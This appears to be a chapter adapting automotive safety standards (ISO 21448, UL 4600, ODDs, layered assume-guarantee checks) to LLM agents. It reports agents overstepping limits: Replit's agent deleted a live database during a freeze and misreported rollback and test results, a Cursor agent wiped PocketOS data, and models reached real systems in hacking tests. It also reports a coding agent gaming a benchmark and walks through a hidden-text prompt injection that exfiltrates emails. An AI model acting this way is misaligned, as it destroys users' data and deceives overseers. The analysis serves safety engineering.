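*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's loop in a notation that helps locate its errors. At step *t* the world is in a true state *s*ₜ, which the agent cannot observe directly. The agent plans from a goal *g* and a belief *b*ₜ about that state, and after each action it updates the belief from a partial observation of the result. An error in the belief can therefore affect every later plan.

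Three common failures of agents fit into this loop. The first is an invented fact, a part of the agent's belief that no observation supports. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that makes up a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. The insufficiency is that a language model can produce a plausible rule whether or not one exists. The triggering condition is a task that requires a rule nobody supplied.

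A misread system state is a belief that contradicts *s*ₜ. Krentsel and colleagues describe tests in which Claude models attempted hacking exercises in a supposedly isolated environment. The prompts said it had no internet access, but a partner company had misconfigured it. In three of 141,006 reviewed runs, the models reached the production systems of real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. The misconfiguration was an ordinary fault, but continuing despite evidence that the systems were real was a functional insufficiency. The false statement in the prompts was part of the triggering condition.

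An overstepped instruction is an action that goes beyond what the user allowed. The model may have inferred the wrong goal from a vague request or lost track of a limit the user stated many steps earlier. Lin and colleagues list both among the eighteen "triggering causes" in their survey. ISO's more precise vocabulary separates them. A vague request is a triggering condition because it is part of the situation, while losing track of a limit is a performance insufficiency because it belongs to the agent. A developer can reduce the effect of vague requests by having the agent ask for clarification, but the remedy for losing track of limits is a better model or software that enforces them.

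"Malfunction" is a poor word for these failures because it suggests the wrong remedies. Duplication is a standard defence against breakdowns, such as fitting a car with a second computer in case the first fails. It would help little here because a second copy of the same language model has the same insufficiencies. For a similar reason, Krentsel and colleagues warn against relying on additional AI reviewers that work from the same incomplete requirements.

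An agent's error can also become irreversible sooner than an emergency brake's. A car's perception system examines the road many times a second, so one misread image may not matter if the next ones are right, whereas an agent could delete a database with a single wrong command.

The standards give little help with ambiguous language. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026), a study of language models in driver assistance, points out that ISO 21448 acknowledges uncertainty and performance limits but doesn't specify how engineers should expose, compare and audit different readings of the same situation. This is a large omission for an agent that takes instructions in plain English.

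### Requirement gaps and model gaps

Krentsel and colleagues propose their own scheme for software that agents write. Developers check a program against a set of requirements, using a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the environment in which the program will run. The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. The model gap is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one.

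In the main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every test, but it did not store the values. Because the values in the speed test followed a predictable pattern, the program could regenerate them when asked. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever a customer puts into it, which was a requirement gap. The predictable test data were a model gap, since real customers store arbitrary values.

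A requirement gap is nearly the same as an insufficiency of specification. The model gap matches less closely. A false assumption about the surroundings could count as an insufficient specification in ISO 21448, because the standard includes requirements derived from assumptions about other systems. It could also mean that a hazardous scenario is still in area 3. Performance insufficiency does not fit naturally under either gap, because both concern the standard by which people judge a program, not the ability of whoever wrote it. A certifier of agents needs that concept, because rewording the requirements will not fix a model that obeys a clear instruction only 99 times in 100.

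Unlike ISO 21448, the scheme accounts for systems whose own search can lead them to a gap. The position of a road sign that triggers emergency braking does not depend on the braking system. But a coding agent tries one solution after another until the tests pass, and this search is quite likely to find any gap that makes passing easier. The developer therefore cannot treat a gap as a rare coincidence that the agent may never meet.

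Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify either gap as closed. People often learn what they want only when they see a program do something else, and a proof covers only the environment specified in it. They make an exception for bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where engineers can state the requirement exactly and cover every input. The refund limit in the airline agent's guard comes close to this, because engineers can state it exactly and check that the guard enforces it. They cannot do the same for the rule that the agent should treat passengers sensibly.

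### A worked case: the deletion of SaaStr's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also been told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to act.

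When Lemkin then asked whether he could restore the data, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation said a rollback included database changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data.

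The case fits ISO's chain link by link.

| Link | Emergency brake | Replit's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency of specification | The requirements do not cover signs on bends | Nothing in the design kept an agent doing development work away from live data |
| Performance insufficiency | The camera system confuses some signs with vehicles | The model does not reliably obey a standing instruction |
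| Triggering condition | A sign at a particular angle | Database queries that returned nothing, during a freeze |
| Hazardous behaviour | Hard braking on a clear road | Destructive commands on the live database |
| Other conditions for harm | A lorry close behind | The database held real records, and the command ran without anyone's approval |
| Failure to control the event | The lorry driver cannot stop in time | The agent's false answer about the rollback delayed recovery |
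| Harm | Injuries | Lost data and working time, until the rollback |

Some of these entries are more certain than others. Most of the public record comes from Lemkin's posts, and the report of empty queries comes from the agent's own explanation, in which it also said that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence because it is more output from the same model, which had already given a false answer about the rollback. A proper investigation would rerun the task with and without empty query results and count how often the agent issued a destructive command. The entry on specification is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

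Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. The separation is what ISO would call a system modification, the planning mode is a functional restriction, and a better rollback makes the event easier to control. None of these measures makes the model more likely to follow instructions. That is sensible if Replit could not explain why the model had failed to follow them, and the separation protects the data even when the model ignores instructions.

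The deletion moved one scenario out of area 3 for Replit, and should have done so for other developers who heard about it. Despite the publicity, in April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 through the programming tool Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with all its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. A scenario is "known" in ISO's sense only to a developer who has heard of it and tested for it. A standard for agents could list such incidents as prompts, as UL 4600 does for cars, so that no developer could fairly claim not to have known about them.

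### When nobody can locate the insufficiency

Suppose the emergency brake used a handwritten rule, such as "treat any flat reflecting object wider than 1.5 metres as a vehicle". An engineer who learned about the sign could find the rule, see which other objects would cause the same mistake, and change the rule. A trained network has no such rule to find, so the engineer has only a collection of pictures that the network gets wrong.

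Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* why the behaviour of AI models is hard to predict. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI, defines an AI model as something that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Such a model can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, and a slight change in the input can change the output significantly. However, they warn against attributing all the risk to these properties, because the road is open to everyone and a car with handwritten software would also meet situations that nobody foresaw. In their view, developers should distinguish between the risk from an unpredictable world and the risk from learned components.

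ISO's definition still applies despite this difficulty because it does not require anyone to locate an insufficiency. It covers any limit, known or unknown, that contributes to hazardous behaviour, and ISO explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. The process is harder to carry out, because engineers can reason from a known weakness to the conditions that would expose it in a conventional system, but with a learned model they mostly have to guess at the weakness from observed failures. They also cannot be sure that a fix has worked. Further training on pictures of signs may correct the mistakes in those pictures but leave similar ones, or create new mistakes elsewhere.

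The word "specification" poses a further problem for language models. Nobody wrote a complete description of how the model should behave in every conversation, so its specification is incomplete nearly everywhere. An investigator can therefore truthfully report an insufficiency of specification after any accident, but this explains almost nothing. The notion is useful only if the developer describes the insufficiency as a measurable tendency. For example, a reviewer can check the claim "When a query returns nothing during a freeze, the model issues a command that changes data in 3 of 1,000 trials" (an invented figure), and a later version can improve on that rate. "The model sometimes ignores instructions" is too vague for this.

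Feakins and colleagues took roughly this approach in their study of language models that help control cars. They named the kinds of behaviour that matter for safety, such as refusing a command, responding far too late, and steering when the request concerned speed, without trying to find the cause of each failure inside the model. Average response times were tolerable in some configurations, but the slowest responses and the refusals still ruled out safe use. With 30 trials, they could show that such failures occur but not how often they would occur on the road.

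The airline agent suits this treatment because its developer can run thousands of realistic requests and sort the wrong actions into a few kinds. The general assistant could go wrong in too many ways for a developer to measure each one, so its safety case would have to rely more on limits outside the model.

### Foreseeable misuse and deliberate abuse

ISO 21448 also covers use that the manufacturer did not intend but could reasonably foresee, provided the user does not mean to cause harm. Such misuse may come from simple overconfidence in the system. ISO distinguishes two kinds. Direct misuse can itself set off hazardous behaviour, so ISO treats it as a possible triggering condition. For example, a driver might fit a bicycle rack in front of the radar and make the car brake for no reason. Indirect misuse does not cause the behaviour, but makes it harder to control or its consequences worse.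 A passenger who has unfastened the seat belt will suffer more from the same braking.

Both kinds of misuse occur with agents. A programmer who gives the coding agent a live database to experiment on, against the maker's advice, commits direct misuse if this leads to a deletion. Approving every command without reading it is indirect misuse. ISO 21448 has a similar example, in which a driver stops watching the road while an assistance system steers. Harm occurs only if a camera also fails to detect the inattention and the system makes a steering error. The inability to detect the misuse is itself a functional insufficiency. By this reasoning, the maker of a coding agent would have to do more than tell users to pay attention. It would also have to ask whether its harness can detect that someone has approved 200 commands at one per second.

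ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. One example in the draft (ISO, 2021) is a driver who fools a hands-on-wheel sensor with a substitute hand. An agent standard should instead follow UL 4600, which includes foreseeable abuse. The driver has to obtain a device and risks his own life, which keeps the practice fairly rare. A passenger who invents a bereavement to get a refund from the airline agent only has to type a few sentences, and loses nothing if the agent refuses. The agent will therefore face such attempts in ordinary use.

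### Prompt injection: a triggering condition that someone chooses

In one possible prompt injection, a user asks the general assistant to compare prices for a washing machine. One of the web pages contains text, invisible to a human reader, directing the assistant to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. The assistant takes the text for an instruction and sends the emails.

This case fits ISO's chain easily. The performance insufficiency is that the language model cannot reliably separate its user's instructions from other text. The hidden text is the triggering condition, sending the emails is the hazardous behaviour, and the loss of privacy is the harm. The risk is harder to estimate.

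For the emergency brake, an engineer can multiply three quantities:

rate of harm = *f* × *p* × *q*

Here *f* is how often the car meets a misleading sign, *p* is the chance that such a sign makes it brake, and *q* is the chance that the braking injures someone. To use invented figures, a car that meets one such sign every 10,000 kilometres, brakes for one in 1,000 of them, and injures someone in one in 20 of those cases would cause one injury per 200 million kilometres. Traffic and road data can support such estimates, though not easily. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) groups triggering conditions into weather and light, road layout, communication and interference, other road users, and the vehicle's own behaviour, and notes that engineers need new kinds of statistics to describe them.

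An attacker changes all three quantities. The attacker sets *f* by deciding how many pages carry the text, so it is no longer a natural frequency. The attacker can also raise *p* by testing many wordings on a private copy of the assistant and using the best one, and can raise *q* by choosing victims with something to steal. If a text works once in 100 attempts and 100,000 assistants read it, about 1,000 attacks will succeed. Last year's count of attacks is a poor guide to next year's, since a new wording can spread within days. Data on natural frequencies therefore cannot show that prompt injection is rare enough to ignore.

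A developer can measure *p* under the best attacks skilled testers can devise, although better attackers may exist. The developer can also limit what a successful attack can do, for instance by requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. That limit holds regardless of the number of attacks, as long as users read what they approve. An acceptable figure should be chosen as part of setting validation targets, but no target for prompt injection should depend on an assumed rate of attacks.

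### The split between safety and security

The 2021 draft of ISO 21448 states that security risks can lead to hazardous behaviour "that needs to be addressed", but it excludes security, and ISO leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434. A safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industrial automation group, makes a similar division. It covers only functional safety, assumes that the underlying mechanisms already provide adequate security, and calls for a separate analysis of threats to the finished system.

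There are good reasons for the split. Safety engineers estimate how often conditions occur, while security engineers consider what an attacker could do with a given amount of skill, money and access. The two groups have different training, and a combined document might serve neither well. Security also changes faster, and a developer that had to reopen its entire safety case whenever someone published a new injection text would never finish it. Security testers may also want to keep attacks that work confidential, whereas reviewers of a safety case need to see the evidence.

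Separating safety from security works less well when each side assumes the other has done the work. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body, lists as a risky assumption the belief that approval of a system's safety always includes adequate approval of its security. Some industries therefore connect the two subjects. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, the document for machinery concentrates on malicious actions that could affect safety functions. A code of practice for British railways, published by NPSA, the government's protective security authority, covers how safety and security interact and how to resolve conflicts between them.

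Software agents give a stronger reason to connect safety and security work, because the same insufficiency can cause both accidents and successful attacks. Suppose a coding agent reads an old file in which a colleague wrote "delete the customer table before the next run". Nobody is attacking the company, but the agent may obey the note just as it would an attacker's text. A safety team that ignored prompt injection would miss this case, and a security team looking for attackers might too.

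Attackers can also exploit an agent's ordinary mistakes. Coding agents often try to install software packages that do not exist, because the model has invented the names. Krentsel and colleagues report that attackers register such names in advance, so that a package exists when another agent makes the same mistake. Analysts would miss this danger if they considered safety and security separately. Safety analysts would see the invented name as harmless because the installation would fail, and security analysts who assumed correct package names would find no way for an attacker to get in.

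The bridging documents from other industries would need changes before they could apply to agents. The railway code leaves out privacy and theft unless they affect safety, and the machinery document has a similar limit. For the general assistant, stolen money and exposed emails are the main losses. A standard for agents would have to cover these losses whether an attacker or an honest mistake caused them.

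The case against a complete split is therefore stronger for agents than for cars, but the two professions need not merge. Security specialists can still devise the attacks and measure how often they succeed. The developer should record the results in the same hazard log as accidental failures, under the insufficiency they share. For the airline agent, this might add only a few entries, since its tools limit what an attacker can gain. The general assistant reads text from strangers all day and has access to its user's bank account, so nearly every hazard in its log would need separate entries for the accident and the attack.

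## The operational design domain: limits on where a system may act

A manufacturer can avoid some hazardous scenarios by keeping the car out of them. For example, if the car's cameras don't work reliably in snow, the manufacturer can refuse to offer rides in snow. The operational design domain (ODD) records such limits. ISO 21448 defines it as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". A safety case is an argument that a system is safe in a given environment, and for a self-driving car the ODD describes that environment.

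### An ODD for a car

Engineers write an ODD using a taxonomy, a tree of definitions that runs from general conditions to specific ones. One branch might lead from weather to rainfall and then to light, moderate and heavy rain. BSI published such a taxonomy for automated driving, PAS 1883, in August 2020, and ISO later published its own, ISO 34503. Both give designers, testers and authorities a shared vocabulary but leave each manufacturer to decide which of the listed conditions its car can handle.

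Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, divide the contents of a car's ODD into stationary elements such as road types and permanent signs, transient elements such as weather, light and traffic, and moving elements such as pedestrians. An invented robotaxi service might write its ODD like this:

| Condition | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
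| Road type | Marked streets in one mapped district, with speed limits up to 50 km/h | Motorways, unmarked roads, level crossings |
| Weather | Dry, or light rain | Heavy rain, snow, ice, visibility below 200 metres |
| Time | 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. | The rest of the night |
| Traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians in ordinary numbers | Closed roads, parades, football crowds |

All the limits apply at once, so a car on a permitted street at noon is outside its ODD if it snows. According to Ünal and colleagues, the car should drive itself only inside the ODD. When it meets a condition in which it may not perform reliably, such as a road without markings, it should either not start or promptly begin a fallback manoeuvre. The operator should exclude roads beyond the car's abilities from the network. Regulators in many markets, including Germany, require cars to stay within their ODD.

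To comply, the car has to recognise the conditions on the list. Ünal and colleagues combined part of ISO 34503 with concepts from the development of automated driving to identify 232 things a car might have to recognise. These include 27 kinds of traffic sign, 55 road markings and 12 weather conditions. The group left out pedestrians and vehicles because existing detectors already handle those well. Training a separate detector for every concept would take enormous effort, so they tested whether general-purpose models that interpret images and text could recognise the concepts without special training.

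### Permitted conditions and conditions in service

An ODD states which conditions a system may meet, but not how often it will meet each one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) explains the difference with a program that tells dogs from cats. The program correctly identifies 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94 percent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86 percent. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the program would be right 90.7 percent of the time. Both testers covered the whole domain, but neither used a realistic mix of cats and dogs.

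The airline agent has the same problem. Suppose 200 of its 2,000 test requests concerned group bookings, and these produced 4 of its 6 wrong actions. After a storm, half of all requests might concern group bookings. At the same error rates, the agent would make about 21 wrong actions per 2,000 requests instead of 6, even though every request would still be inside its ODD.

To fix this, Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the taxonomy. The engineer estimates how common each condition is and describes how conditions depend on one another, such as snow being more likely in winter. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and testers sample their cases using those probabilities. He works this out for automatic trains, whose surroundings change slowly enough for the estimates to stay accurate. Estimates for an agent would go out of date faster, but the airline could at least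 compare last week's requests with its test set.

Conditions in service can also fall outside the ODD. For example, heavy rain may begin halfway through a journey that started in sunshine, and a person or a system then has to notice the change.

### Who enforces the limits

A car without a driver has to keep itself within its limits. According to Koopman and Widen, it should refuse to begin a journey outside its ODD and respond acceptably when an unforeseen event forces it out. It should also resist users who try to take it outside the ODD, for instance by switching on a motorway-only system on a road with cross traffic.

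American regulators investigated a driving automation system after at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles, in which 15 people were injured and one died. According to Koopman and Widen, the common theme in these collisions was that the system did not enforce its operational design domain and did too little to make drivers watch the road. The system was eventually recalled, though not for a specific defect that engineers could reproduce.

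Koopman and Widen consider stopping safely after leaving the ODD easier than recognising that the car has left it. A learned model may be unable to represent the difference between conditions inside and outside the ODD. If its training images contained few people in yellow clothing, it may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. It may treat the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic. In either case, the car would keep driving as though conditions were normal.

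Koopman and Widen therefore propose removing the reference to a given environment from UL 4600's definition of a safety case. The developer would have to show that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints wherever it ends up, though the safety case could make a human operator responsible for enforcing the ODD where appropriate. After a crash, a manufacturer could no longer just say that the car had been outside its ODD. It would have to explain why the car was there and why it did not respond safely.

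Software agents have an advantage here. A car must detect most of its limits through imperfect sensors, whereas many of an agent's limits are settings in ordinary software. The airline agent's refund limit, for instance, does not depend on the language model.

### The argument from the unbounded environment

General-purpose agents seem to lack the environment that a safety case presupposes. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

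1. A safety case needs a bounded environment.
2. A general-purpose agent on the open internet has no bounded environment.
3. Such an agent therefore cannot have a safety case.

UL 4600's definition supports the claim that a safety case needs a bounded environment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give a practical reason for this in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Engineers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings, but for a general-purpose system they would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it and every place anyone might use it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, similarly calls the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate without a defined operating envelope.

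A system can have a safety case even if it operates in an open world, as self-driving cars do. An ODD can limit a robotaxi to certain streets, but nobody can list everything that might appear on them. One robotaxi dragged downed power lines along a street, and another drove into wet concrete. Koopman and Widen add that hazards may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a very large number that are each very rare, so removing the common ones before release would still leave a substantial risk. UL 4600 nevertheless calls for a safety case for such a car, and addresses the remaining uncertainty partly through monitoring in service.

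A more defensible premise is that a safety case needs limits the developer can state and enforce, and an argument about how the system handles surprises within those limits. That argument is harder to make for agents on the internet than for cars on roads. Most road users are trying not to crash, and physics limits how quickly another car can appear. A web page can contain any text, including text an attacker wrote to mislead agents.

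Developers can partly bound a general-purpose agent's environment with a list of permitted tools, permissions on each account, and a sandbox that keeps programs from reaching the rest of the computer. These boundaries can be much more exact than those of a car. A robotaxi company cannot control the weather in its district, but a payment service can reject every transfer above $100, regardless of what the agent has read.

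However, exact limits on actions do not limit what the agent reads. The general assistant may have permission to open only one email account, but anyone can write to that account. Even a short list of tools can have many different effects. An assistant with permission to send email can use the same tool to send a restaurant booking or a copy of the user's tax return.

An agent can also change its own environment. A car barely changes the road it drives on, but the coding agent can install a package that gives it new commands, or write a note that it later reads as an instruction. It might also edit the file that sets its permissions. A developer who checked the environment only at the start of a task would miss these changes. The settings that define the ODD should therefore be stored where the agent cannot edit them, and the harness should check them before each action.

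The developer of a general assistant could support the claim that the assistant never spends more than $100 a day without approval, because that claim depends on a payment limit, but could not yet support the claim that it responds properly to everything it reads. A safety case can be built on limits like this, but it is adequate only if the harm that the permitted actions can still do is acceptable. This would be difficult to show for an assistant that is allowed to email private files.

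### Khlaaf's taxonomy for AI systems

Khlaaf wrote her proposal in March 2023, when the general models in question were GPT-3 and its contemporaries. She takes the ODD from automated driving and replaces its entries about roads and weather with five categories suited to AI:

- **Application or domain** is the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents** include the people who use the system, the people whose data it processes, and any human who checks or corrects it.
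- **Vector** is the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data, the model or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics** include race, age, disability and language.
- **Assets** are things that need protection, such as data, money and computing equipment.

She supports the idea with an analogy to aircraft. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. By the same reasoning, nobody should have to evaluate a general model for every conceivable task before assessing one use of it. A company deploying the model in several fields would assess the risks of each intended use separately.

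Assessors first choose the field of use and the level of detail, which might be the whole product or one component. They go through all the categories and ask what hazards could arise from their combinations. Khlaaf's example is a program that classifies skin cancer from photographs. The hazard is that the training data underrepresent some groups, the trigger is a photograph of non-white skin, and the effect is a greater chance that the program misses a cancer. The entry lists human health as the field, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic. Assessors rate each hazard on a scale of four severities and five frequencies, propose remedies, rate it again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

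For the airline agent, considering the category of protected characteristics might help identify a hazard that a taxonomy for cars would not cover. For example, a passenger with limited English asks to "stop" her morning flight and take the evening one, and the agent cancels the booking instead of changing it. The airline's average error rate could be low even if most of the errors affect passengers who write in a second language.

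The taxonomy works better as a guide to finding hazards than as a boundary. Race is not an operating condition for a skin cancer program, and an agent cannot be "outside" the category of money. Khlaaf limits her proposal to risk assessment, so a developer would still need another way to detect when a running system has left its ODD. She also leaves open how to estimate how often each hazard will occur, which she describes as an unsolved problem for learned models.

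The aircraft analogy is also limited, because an airline cannot turn a passenger jet into another kind of vehicle, while a user can give the general assistant a new use in one sentence. If the developer may deploy the assistant only for assessed uses, either assessors must cover an enormous number of uses or the product stops being general. Khlaaf's position could reasonably lead to the second result. A certifier would then approve the assistant for, say, arranging travel, and the harness would have to restrict it to that use.

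### Three certified layers and a probability

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds the enforcement that Khlaaf leaves out. It proposes three separate layers of checks because different safety questions can be answered at different times. Before an agent acts, someone can check whether its plan fits the user's wishes and the rules. Whether the surroundings are suitable is clear only once the agent has observed them, and whether the action goes safely is clear only while it is happening.

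One example is a robot in a care home, directed by a language model. A carer asks it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water where needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The user layer rejects any plan to enter a room during rest hours. The operational layer then finds that a clinical procedure is under way in room 15 and blocks that visit. It allows the robot into the badly lit corridor to room 12, but only below a certain speed. The functional layer controls the robot's movement and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

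The ODD belongs to the operational layer and has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | In the care home | For the general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Layout, obstacles, movement | Furniture in room 18 | The computer and its connected accounts |
| Perceptual | What the system can observe | Light in the corridor | Whether a page has loaded completely |
| Contextual | Time, occupancy, access restrictions | A procedure in room 15 | Whether the user is present |
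| Governance | Who may authorise what | The carer's permissions | The bank's terms for automated access |
| Social | Privacy and restricted roles | No camera in the bathroom | Other people's messages in the inbox |

Bensalem and colleagues take the physical, perceptual and contextual dimensions from existing work on ODDs and add the other two. (The entries for the general assistant are invented.) The governance dimension is especially useful for software agents because an agent may be technically able to access a website that its user has no right to use, much as a robot may be able to enter a room that the hospital has closed.

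Inside the ODD, the operational layer also sets an "autonomy envelope" (*L*, *Π*, *H*). *L* is the level of autonomy, *Π* is the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* is how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint. For the coding agent on an ordinary day, *L* might allow it to work alone, *Π* might include editing files and running tests, and *H* might be 50 steps. During a code freeze, the layer could remove every command that changes data from *Π* and reduce *H* to 5. The envelope restricts the agent by degrees as conditions get worse, whereas a car's ODD only determines whether the system may drive.

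Each layer has a contract, which consists of an assumption and a guarantee that holds with some probability. The user layer, for instance, assumes that the request comes from an authorised person, and guarantees a plan that breaks no rules. The guarantee of each layer supplies the assumption of the next. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that the guarantees of the user, operational and functional layers hold. The run is safe if all three hold, and

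P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

The formula follows from adding up the failures. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the layers fail in 5, 10 and 8 percent of runs. In the worst case, these failures never occur in the same run, so 23 percent of runs are unsafe and 77 percent are safe. The formula holds even if the layers do not fail independently, which is important because several layers may use the same language model and fail for the same reason.

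With more information the developer can calculate an exact figure. Let *q*₂ be the probability that the operational guarantee holds in runs where the user guarantee holds, and *q*₃ the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both of the others do. Then

P(safe) = *p*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃

If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, *q*₂ and *q*₃ will be higher than *p*₂ and *p*₃. If they are 0.94 and 0.96, the result is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857. A weak layer is hard to make up for. If *p*₂ falls to 0.75, the worst-case figure drops from 0.77 to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99 only raises it to 0.73.

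Some of the paper's other calculations contain errors. One formula adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together to the worst-case figure, which gives 0.830. Bensalem and colleagues present this as a lower bound, but it ignores runs in which all three layers fail, and their own exact calculation gives a lower figure, 0.826. That figure also conflicts with another supposedly exact one, 0.857. If *p*₁ is 0.95 and *q*₂ is 0.94, both guarantees hold in 89.3 percent of runs. The operational guarantee holds in 90 percent overall, so it holds without the user guarantee in only 0.7 percent. The two layers must then fail together in 4.3 percent of runs, but the other calculation assumes 2 percent. The simple worst-case formula is correct, and these errors do not affect it.

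Even 0.857 would be a poor result for a product, since about one run in seven would be unsafe. The formula is more useful for working back from an overall target to a limit for each layer. If an airline wanted at most 3 unsafe runs in 10,000, it could require each layer to fail at most once in 10,000 runs and have a different team test each one. Measuring such rates is difficult because each step of an agent depends on earlier steps, while standard statistical methods assume independent trials. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem and call their formulas a target for certification, which nobody can yet use as a certificate.

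The value for the operational layer also depends on what does the checking. In research that Bensalem and colleagues cite, language models without a dedicated monitor missed 12 percent of ordinary requests outside their domain, and 71 percent when the researchers disguised the requests. A 71 percent failure rate in the operational layer lowers the worst-case figure to about 0.16. A model should therefore not be the only check on whether it is inside its ODD, particularly if it reads text from strangers.

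The claim that three layers are necessary is less convincing for software than for robots. The functional layer mainly prevents collisions and excessive force, which the airline agent cannot cause. The nearest equivalent to that layer is a guard that checks each refund when it is paid. The airline agent also makes much of its plan after looking up the booking, so the layers would have to run again on each turn of its loop. The point about timing still holds, though, because no test before release can establish whether a website that the assistant visits next month will be inside its ODD.

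### Micro-ODDs

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the ODD into "micro-ODDs", each with its own guard, because a single guard for all conditions tends to intervene too often or too crudely. For example, emergency braking triggered by radar may suit heavy traffic, but on an open motorway it would be better to look further ahead with cameras and reduce speed. A detector identifies which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the matching guard.

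The arrangement is only as good as the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to perform without AI, though they have not built one to show this. A detector for a software agent could be simpler still, because the harness knows which system the agent is connected to. The coding agent might have three micro-ODDs:

- In a private copy of the code, it may edit and delete anything, and the guard only keeps it inside that copy.
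- In the shared code, it may propose changes, and the guard requires a programmer to accept them.
- In the live database, it may read records, and the guard blocks any command that would alter them.

The guard for the live database can be very strict without slowing down the agent's ordinary work. A single guard for all three places would either let through dangerous commands or keep interrupting harmless ones, and programmers who are constantly interrupted are likely to approve everything.

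The same method would help the general assistant in a few familiar places. The harness can recognise the address of the user's bank and apply a spending limit there. For an unfamiliar website, it could allow reading but block payments and the entry of personal details. Many useful tasks require those actions on unfamiliar websites, so the user would have to approve the actions or give up the tasks.

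### An ODD for each of the three agents

The three example agents show how far a developer can get in defining an agent's operational design domain. The entries below are invented, but each describes a limit that the developer might want.

| Condition | Airline agent | Coding agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | The booking database and payment service, through six tools | A private copy of the code, a test database, and the live database for reading only | The user's computer, email, bank and shopping accounts, and any website |
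| Users | Passengers logged in to the airline's website | Programmers at the company | The owner of the computer |
| Actions | Changes to the passenger's own booking, and refunds up to the ticket price | Any command inside the private copy, but no change to its own permissions | Anything the user could do with a mouse and keyboard |
| Material it reads | Booking records, and chat messages in two languages | The company's code, and packages from an approved list | Anything that appears on the screen |
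| State of the surroundings | The database responds, and a clerk is available | A recent backup exists, and no freeze is in force | No fraudulent websites or hidden instructions |
| How the harness detects an exit | It compares each tool request with the booking and checks the services | The sandbox refuses access, and a program reads the freeze setting | It can detect some payments and new recipients, but not most changes in content |

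The airline agent's ODD is at least as precise as a robotaxi's. The chat is its weakest entry because a passenger can type anything. All six tools can act only on the passenger's own booking, which limits the damage an unexpected message can do, but the agent could still give false advice about refunds.

Writing the coding agent's ODD reveals that its password gives it too much access. The ODD allows the agent only to read the live database, but the password also allows changes. An instruction to "only read" would leave enforcement to the language model. The company should replace the password with a read-only one, so that the database enforces the limit. An assessor could look for such mismatches in any agent by comparing its ODD with its actual permissions, without knowing how the model works.

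The general assistant's ODD fails for two reasons. Its entries for systems, actions and reading material exclude almost nothing, so they are no use for hazard analysis. The entry about its surroundings does exclude something, but neither the assistant nor the harness can reliably check it, because they cannot reliably tell a fraudulent website from a genuine one. A car's ODD would have the same problem if it permitted driving only where nothing unexpected will happen.

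The developer could improve the assistant's operational design domain with an approved list of websites, a spending limit, and a rule that the assistant may write only to existing contacts. These limits are enforceable, and a safety case could use them. But they would also make the assistant more like a domain-specific agent, which is not the product the developer set out to sell. The variety of tasks the assistant accepts would still be a separate problem, even on approved websites.

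### An exit that nobody noticed

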